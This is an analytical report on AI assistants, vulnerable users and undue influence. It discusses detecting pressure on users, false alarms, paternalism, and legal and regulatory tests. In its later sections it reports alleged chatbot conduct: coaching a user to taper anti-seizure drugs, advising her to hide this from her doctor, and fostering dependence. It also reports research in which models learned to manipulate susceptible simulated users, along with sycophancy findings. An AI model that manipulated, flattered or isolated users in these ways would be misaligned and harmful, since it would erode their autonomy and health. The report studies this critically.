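In 112 of the eldercare cases, the researchers compared a patient who wanted the worse option with an adult child who wanted it for her. Overall, the models gave way to the child about as much as to the patient. This is a serious failure for a system that is supposed to defer to the patient. A patient with capacity is entitled to choose the worse treatment, so there is some reason to go along with her, but her child's preference is at best evidence of hers. The models also often went ahead without asking what the patient wanted.

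### Predicting what a person would want

An assistant that knew Margaret well could notice that a request was out of character. Most research on predicting preferences aims instead to help doctors treat patients who can no longer decide. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), relatives' accuracy in predicting what these patients would want rarely exceeds 68%.

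In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026), Sim, Quek and colleagues had 15 people aged 41 to 68 train an AI agent to speak for them about resuscitation. The participants then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed, and agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. That is encouraging, but the group was small and well educated, and people's choices about resuscitation may be fairly easy to predict once the agent knows how they feel about living with a terminal illness. The workshops also could not show whether participants would still agree with the agent a few years later. Some participants wanted a human to sign off on the agent's decisions.

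Predicting a wider range of choices looks harder. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), researchers interviewed 46 people and had a language model predict 25 of each person's decisions. Follow-up questions adapted to the person's answers gave the model a better picture of their personality but did not improve its predictions. Even if the assistant knew that Margaret was generous, it would not know whether she would give Paul everything.

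Some ethicists want to train a model on a patient's own writing and records, and call this a personalised patient preference predictor. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the idea, partly because the right treatment often depends on how the patient would weigh risks and benefits. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* replies that imitating her writing is a different task from predicting her medical choices, though it accepts that the model could do well if she had written about the matter at hand. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* adds that even an accurate prediction is an inference, not a preference she has considered and authorised for use.

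That distinction matters even more for Margaret, because she can still speak for herself. If a prediction conflicts with her request, the assistant has a reason to ask her about it, but not to act on the prediction instead.

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant receives 10,000 requests to give away money, 1% of them made under pressure. Its detector catches 80% of the pressured requests and correctly passes 95% of those made freely.

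| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressured | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Free | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged requests, or 14%, come from people under pressure. Freely made requests are so common that even a detector with a small error rate flags more of them than requests made under pressure.

A filter's alarms can be correct less often in use than on a benchmark if risky requests are rarer in use. After Fan and colleagues retrained a filter, it caught 96% of the risky requests in their benchmark, and 96% of its alarms were correct. But half of the requests in that benchmark were risky. If only 1% were risky and the filter made errors at the same rates, about 20% of its alarms would be correct.

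Asking flagged people a private question would help to sort their requests. On the earlier figures, 48 of the 80 pressured people and about 25 of the 495 free people would not confirm what they had asked for, so about two-thirds of those still flagged would be under pressure. But the other 32 pressured people would say yes, and their requests would go through along with those of the 20 people the detector missed. The assistant would still fail more than half of the people under pressure.

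### Choosing a response

The flagged requests come from about six people choosing freely for every one under pressure. A response is worth applying to all of them only if it helps a pressured person more than six times as much as it harms a free one.

| Response | Cost to someone choosing freely | Help to someone under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask privately | A minute, and perhaps some offence | She can say no, if nobody is watching |
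| Delay | Lost time, which matters if she is dying or in pain | Time to tell somebody, but also more evenings with Paul |
| Suggest independent advice | Some time and perhaps a fee | A meeting without Paul |
| Refer to a human | Loss of privacy, perhaps an investigation | Somebody can check the facts |
| Refuse | She loses the help she asked for | Little, if Paul can write the letter himself |

A private question easily passes this test. A short delay often passes too when the request involves money, because stolen money is rarely recovered. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,082 Reddit posts and 3,933 posts from the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba about scams against older people. Among the posts that reported whether any money was recovered, only 5.5% on Reddit and 9.4% on Tieba described even a partial recovery.

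Warnings alone may do little. In 68% of the Reddit posts that recorded a reaction, the older person resisted the warning or stayed involved with the scammer. The true rate may be lower, because people probably post when a warning has failed. One grandfather dismissed the police because he trusted his own understanding of his bank's alerts. Wang and colleagues also note that relatives who spot a scam may have no legal authority to stop it. They favour temporary holds on payments, with review and safeguards for the person's autonomy. Unlike a bank, Margaret's assistant cannot impose a hold and can only delay its own part in the transfer.

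Arranging independent advice takes more effort than asking a question, but it can do more good. English lenders already rely on a solicitor's confirmation that advice was given before they make some loans, and the assistant could offer to find Margaret a solicitor whom Paul did not choose.

The assistant should also consider what will happen after it sends each letter. Margaret's doctor will have to discuss stopping dialysis with her and can assess her capacity before anything happens, so it seems reasonable to draft that letter, include her reasons in her own words, and suggest that she see the doctor alone. Her bank may simply make the payment, so the assistant should ask more questions about the letter to the bank.

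If the assistant referred the matter to Margaret's daughter, it would disclose Margaret's finances to someone who may want the money herself. So it would usually be better to ask Margaret whom she trusts and offer to help her write to that person. If she says Paul has threatened to leave her without food, the assistant does not need to work through the other criteria. It should ask whether she is safe and offer to put her in touch with someone who can help straight away.

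Refusal is harder to justify on suspicion alone. Chang and colleagues counted a refusal as the best outcome and a gentler letter as a partial failure, but a woman who is afraid of her boyfriend may need something to show him that evening. They also scored whether the reply named the control, challenged her self-blame and affirmed her right to decide. An assistant can do all of that without refusing, although it would then help write a letter that her boyfriend may use against her. Refusal makes more sense if Paul himself is typing in Margaret's name, because then the request is not hers.

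### Privacy, paternalism and bias

To find out whether Margaret has become isolated, an assistant would have to monitor her calls and messages, and perhaps listen for other people in the room. That is a lot of surveillance for a 1% risk. *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams* (2026) proposes small language models that run on the person's own device and update their risk estimate with each message. This could keep her conversations off a company's servers, but Paul could still pick up the tablet and read them. If he found a note that he might be exploiting her, he could become dangerous.

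A more limited assistant would use only what Margaret tells it, keep no visible record of its suspicions, and ask before looking at anything else. It would miss more cases, because a single conversation is weak evidence of isolation or of a stable wish. That may be acceptable in a system that so many innocent people would have in their homes.

The paternalism objection is that Margaret is an adult and nobody appointed the software to supervise her. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers an assistant that refuses, on moral grounds, to buy its user meat. The refusal is not coercion if the user can freely use another assistant, but it could be if everyone had to shop through that one. Margaret may be closer to the second situation than most users, because if she is housebound and finds it hard to write, the assistant may be her only way to reach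 her bank without asking Paul.

This is a strong argument against refusal, but a weaker one against asking. Chang and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that a good reply leaves the woman free to reject what it says about her relationship. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) draw on an account in which people depend on other people and sources of information to make autonomous decisions. They argue that language models could provide some of that support when patients give consent. Both arguments depend on the assistant accepting the person's answer. If Margaret has said in private that she understands the gift and wants to make it, and nothing new has happened, the assistant would be pressuring her by asking a fifth question.

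Disabled users would probably get more than their share of false alarms. Many of them depend on carers, see few people and need help to write, and a detector could count each of these as a warning sign. Fan and colleagues treat secrecy as sometimes acceptable for younger adults but as a strong sign of hidden abuse for older ones. Their policy for one filter also calls for extra caution whenever a user who seems cognitively impaired asks for more than information about money, medicine or law. They warn against assuming incapacity and advise developers to treat age as only one cue among several, but an 84-year-old might still have to explain a harmless secret such as a surprise party.

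Models may also take a narrow view of what disabled people need. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, gave seven models and 35 professionals fictional cases of people with conditions such as autism, and asked whether each person needed long-term help. The models and the physicians answered yes less often than the psychologists. They also interpreted "basic life needs" mainly as survival and self-care, and gave less weight to communication and company. An assistant that did the same could miss why Margaret would reward Paul for two years of conversation, and so treat her gift as more suspicious than it is.

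An AI assistant could base suspicion on what another person has done, such as hiding letters or setting a deadline, and not on the user's age or diagnosis. Capacity law in England similarly bars anyone from concluding that a person lacks capacity merely because of their age or condition. Developers could also test for bias by sending an assistant the same request many times, with the user mentioning dementia in half of the messages, and comparing how often it asks a question, delays or refuses in each half.

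## When the AI system is the source of influence

Suppose Paul has done nothing wrong. Margaret talks to the assistant every evening, and on bad days she tells it that dialysis is not worth it. It agrees each time, warmly and at length. After a year she asks it to draft the letter to her doctor. If the assistant's policy is to defer to her, it will write the letter, because she wants to stop. But its replies may have helped produce that wish, so it may be acting partly on its own influence.

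Asking her in private, which helps when Paul is the problem, would not help here. She would say yes and mean it.

### Would a judge presume undue influence?

An assistant cannot be sued, so any claim would have to be against the company behind it. But a judge could still ask the two questions behind the presumption: whether there was a position of influence, and whether the decision calls for an explanation.

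A user's relationship with a chatbot can look like one of trust and dependence. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) list signs that a user is becoming exposed to a chatbot's influence, including handing over important choices, declaring an exclusive intimacy and becoming distressed when it is unavailable. Features such as permanent memory and constant availability add to the risk. They argue that the harm usually comes from the course of the relationship rather than any single reply, so a judge who read only the last conversation could easily miss it.

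A pending lawsuit describes an extreme case. Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and spent most of her time at home. By 2025 she was averaging more than 1,500 messages a week with OpenAI's ChatGPT and had told it she saw it "as a friend", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*. After Wan learned that she was losing her job, she asked ChatGPT to help her lower her dose of an anti-seizure drug, which she feared was affecting her memory and speech.

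Her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping the drug over about 25 days, later sped it up, and described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that they also allege it once advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. The logs reportedly show that she raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times and that ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors. She died in February 2026 of what the medical examiner called sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested the claim that reducing the drug contributed to her death.

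If the allegations are true, Wan had the kind of relationship that would worry a judge. But she may also have been looking for someone to agree with her. In a separate exchange about an antidepressant, she herself suggested cutting the pills without telling the doctor, and ChatGPT reportedly replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that". A friend might say the same, but a doctor or pharmacist who said it would be failing in a duty to her. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents rely on a similar idea, claiming that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. They don't have to prove that anyone overbore her will to make that claim.

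It is less obvious what would count as a transaction that calls for an explanation. The assistant receives no gift, and its developer may gain if Margaret buys a subscription or talks to it for longer, but not if she stops dialysis. T's mother also gained nothing from her daughter's refusal of blood, so a lack of gain doesn't rule out undue influence. A more useful sign would be a decision with serious drawbacks that fits what the assistant has been saying better than it fits anything the user wanted before. An assistant with a long memory could check for this because it has a record of its own replies, whereas a bank has much less information about a borrower's marriage.

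Independent advice would have to come from outside the conversation. If Margaret opened a new chat with the same model, she would probably get the same agreement. A rival company's model might be only slightly better, since developers use similar data and training methods. Her doctor could advise her about dialysis and a solicitor about her savings, if the assistant had not chosen them. The allegation about secrecy matters so much in Wan's case because her doctor was the obvious independent adviser, and a user who hides a decision from her doctor loses that protection.

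One reason for the presumption is that private pressure is hard to prove, but a chatbot's conversations may survive word for word. They are difficult to get because the company usually has the records, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that a record detailed enough to explain a medical error may also contain intimate information about the patient. It might be enough to require the company to give the conversations to the user or her estate and explain how it trained the system. A judge could then look for influence directly instead of presuming it.

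### Do "intentional" and "illegitimate" fit?

The four conditions for involuntary consent require the influence to be external, and an assistant's influence plainly is. They also require it to be intentional, which is harder to establish because nobody at the company decided that Margaret should stop dialysis.

Some families say the intent to influence users lay in the product's design. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes a complaint by the parents of Adam Raine, who say that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him and that his death resulted from "deliberate design choices". Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes an allegation that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI retired in February 2026, had features "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency". These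 are also only allegations. Even if they are true, a company can intend its users to keep coming back without intending any particular decision they make.

Training can also produce manipulation that nobody planned. In experiments published in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

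A test that requires intent would miss both cases. It seems better to ask whether the developer knew, or should have known, that its training rewarded this kind of influence. California law already uses similar wording about an influencer's knowledge of the victim's vulnerability. Lawyers who see undue influence as impaired consent would not need to show what the developer knew or should have known.

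Whether the influence is legitimate depends on the assistant's role. Friends are free to flatter each other, but a financial adviser who praises every plan her client suggests is doing her job badly. Users treat assistants as both friends and advisers. Craigie's stricter standard, written for people whose role is to support someone else's decisions, seems to fit better when the user is deciding about treatment or money.

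Flattery from an AI system can affect what people intend to do. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies higher and trusted the model more. The experiments measured participants' intentions shortly afterwards, so they do not show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

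AI systems can also influence people through argument. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK, in conversations about 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, mostly because they included more factual claims in their replies. But the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the claims less accurate. The Victorian test for wills allows persuasion, and fraudulent calumny covers only dishonest or reckless accusations, so neither would apply to an assistant that persuades Margaret with confident mistakes.

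### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

Experiments can show that influence is possible, but not how often it goes wrong in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Language models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated three risks in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe: that the user would form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not her own, or act against her values.

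They call this disempowerment potential because a user's values are seldom clear from a transcript. They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or saying she regretted following the advice.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her values | 0.018% |
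| Signs of value judgments that were not her own | None found |
| User severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | About 0.3% |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. Risk was also more common in the conversations most relevant to this report. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

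The model agreed too readily with what users already believed more often than it invented facts. When users acted against their values, they typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written or coached. Some came back and said "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Frankfurt's addict says something similar about his craving. These users also resemble the coerced testator in *Wingrove*, except that they did not notice anything wrong until they had sent the message.

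Regret is imperfect evidence, though. Someone whose message ends a relationship may regret it because of how it turned out, and might have written something just as bad herself. Missed cases are probably more common, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. The rates in the table are therefore likely too low.

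User approval is an even worse guide. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only in conversations with signs that users had acted against their values or adopted someone else's judgments, and those signs often included regret. A developer who trained a model on these ratings alone could easily reward the conversations that users had most reason to worry about.

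To test whether Anthropic's training does this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful deference. They generated up to 32 replies to each and used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to select the best. Selecting from more replies did not make the results much better or worse in this respect. So the preference model did not push Claude towards taking over people's decisions, or reliably push it away from doing so.

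Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the company's own models did the rating. Those ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a generous standard on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The researchers published their instructions to the models, so other companies could repeat the study on their own conversations, but outsiders would need Anthropic's help to repeat it on Claude's.

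The study also could not track a person across conversations. Margaret's year of evening chats would have appeared as hundreds of separate conversations, most of which might have looked like ordinary sympathy.

### Wishes that change under the system's influence

The assistance game treats the person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, instead treats them as something the system's actions can change. The system can then do well either by giving the person what she wants or by changing what she wants.

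Suppose, with invented scores, that the assistant can either stay neutral about dialysis or keep dwelling on its burdens.

| | Judged by her present wishes | Judged by the wishes she would have after a year of gloomy talk |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant stays neutral; she continues | 5 | −2 |
| Assistant dwells on the burdens; she stops | −5 | 8 |

If the assistant stays neutral, Margaret keeps her present wishes and ends the year with a score of 5. If it dwells on the burdens, her wishes change and she ends the year with a score of 8. An assistant that aimed to maximize her satisfaction at the end of the year would therefore talk her out of dialysis, while one that respected her present wishes would not. The scores don't determine whether her present wishes or her later ones should count.

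According to Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Carroll and colleagues showed that existing training methods that infer goals from a person's behaviour already favour her earlier preferences, while training on her ratings favours the preferences she has after interacting with the AI system.

Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, under which the system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences in the model. The rule forbids dwelling on the burdens, which scores −5 by Margaret's present wishes, compared with 5 for doing nothing. But it would also stop the assistant from encouraging her to try an exercise class that she dreads now but would later be glad of. Doing nothing always passes, so Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend inaction much of the time. And an assistant that Margaret talks to every evening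 cannot really do nothing, since a flat or evasive answer may also influence her.

Their own proposal, constructive alignment, accepts that influence is unavoidable and tries to limit it. They describe each step of a conversation as

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

where x is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences, b is her beliefs, a is what the AI system does, and m is how its designers have set up the interaction. All three of the first group can change at each step. Separating a from m is useful for questions of responsibility, because a developer may not have foreseen a particular reply but did choose to give the assistant a permanent memory and a warm voice.

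The system should then try to improve the person's life within five constraints. Most resemble something courts, clinicians or philosophers already use.

| Constraint | What it requires | Nearest existing idea |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her short-term wants and deeper values do not end up in lasting conflict | Frankfurt's endorsement of one's own desires |
| Reflective endorsement | She still approves when she looks back | Gratitude or regret after treatment |
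| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to what they would otherwise have been | Causation: would she have chosen this anyway? |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual mistakes do not get worse | Understanding the relevant information |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | Waiting and asking again |

If the assistant has thoroughly persuaded Margaret, she will approve on reflection, so reflective endorsement has the same weakness Christman found in theories based on a person's present attitudes.

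Bounded influence is meant to catch that case. At each time t, the system compares her expected preferences under its own policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, and adds up the differences:

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]), with Σ Δₜ ≤ B and every Δₜ ≤ δ

Suppose her wish to continue dialysis would stay at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the assistant were neutral. With her actual assistant, it falls to 0.75, 0.65 and 0.50 over three months. The differences are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, which add up to 0.50. If the total allowance B is 0.40, the assistant has influenced her too much. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but as written it limits how far they may be from the baseline at any time, however slowly they got there.

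Nobody can observe how Margaret would have answered with the neutral assistant. A developer could estimate the assistant's effect by randomly giving people different versions and comparing their later answers, but that would measure only average influence. If a flattering assistant made half its users keener on dialysis and the other half keener to stop, the average might not change. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the limits open. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from something like addiction. The proposal helps identify what a developer would have to measure, but no assistant could apply it yet.

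### What the published rules require

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

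The first ban resembles the four conditions for involuntary consent, especially in requiring that the influence cause the choice. But it covers techniques with either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a regulator does not have to prove that the company intended harm. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the ban can apply even if a system learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, but it does not cover lawful persuasion. Ordinary flattery is a difficult case because users often ask for it and any harm may take months to appear.

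Developers' own rules cover more everyday influence. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. It adds that if Claude would not be comfortable telling a person how it is influencing her, something has probably gone wrong. It also accepts a person's reliance on Claude only if she would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is close to Frankfurt's test.

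OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, forbids the assistant from steering users toward its own agenda by manipulating them or leaving out relevant facts. An assistant that agrees with everything Margaret says has no agenda, so its behavior falls under a separate rule against sycophancy. Since October 2025, the Model Spec has also instructed the assistant not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The instruction about isolation resembles an item on undue influence checklists.

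A rule against persuasion can itself cause harm. PPC Land's *parents sue openai after chatgpt drug advice killed their son* describes a complaint that quotes an OpenAI document, apparently an earlier version of its rules, as barring the model from persuading users not to take drugs. The document included the caveat that "presenting information alone may be influential". The complaint alleges that the model gave the parents' son increasingly specific answers, including the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another. If that is right, a model can follow a neutrality rule and still help someone towards a dangerous choice.

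| Rule | Nearest legal test | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | The four conditions, without a strict need for intention | Regulators can investigate; experiments can show whether a technique changes decisions |
| Anthropic's constitution | Limits on the methods of influence, plus endorsement on reflection | Whether Claude follows it in test conversations |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Abuse of influence for one's own ends, plus isolation | Whether its models follow it in test conversations |

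Test conversations are a reasonable check on single replies, and anybody can run them. They are much weaker at detecting slow influence, because a tester would have to pretend to be Margaret for a year. Outsiders also can't tell from a published rule what the company rewarded in training. An independent body with access to real conversations could look for both. It could also contact a random sample of consenting users a month after an assistant helped them with an important decision, ask whether they would make the same decision again, and compare users of more and less agreeable versions of the same model.

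A survey a month later would be too late for someone who had stopped dialysis. The assistant could show Margaret what she said about dialysis a year ago, and how it replied, before it drafts her letter. It could also suggest that she tell her doctor how often she and the assistant have talked about stopping, so the doctor knows to ask what she thought before those conversations began.
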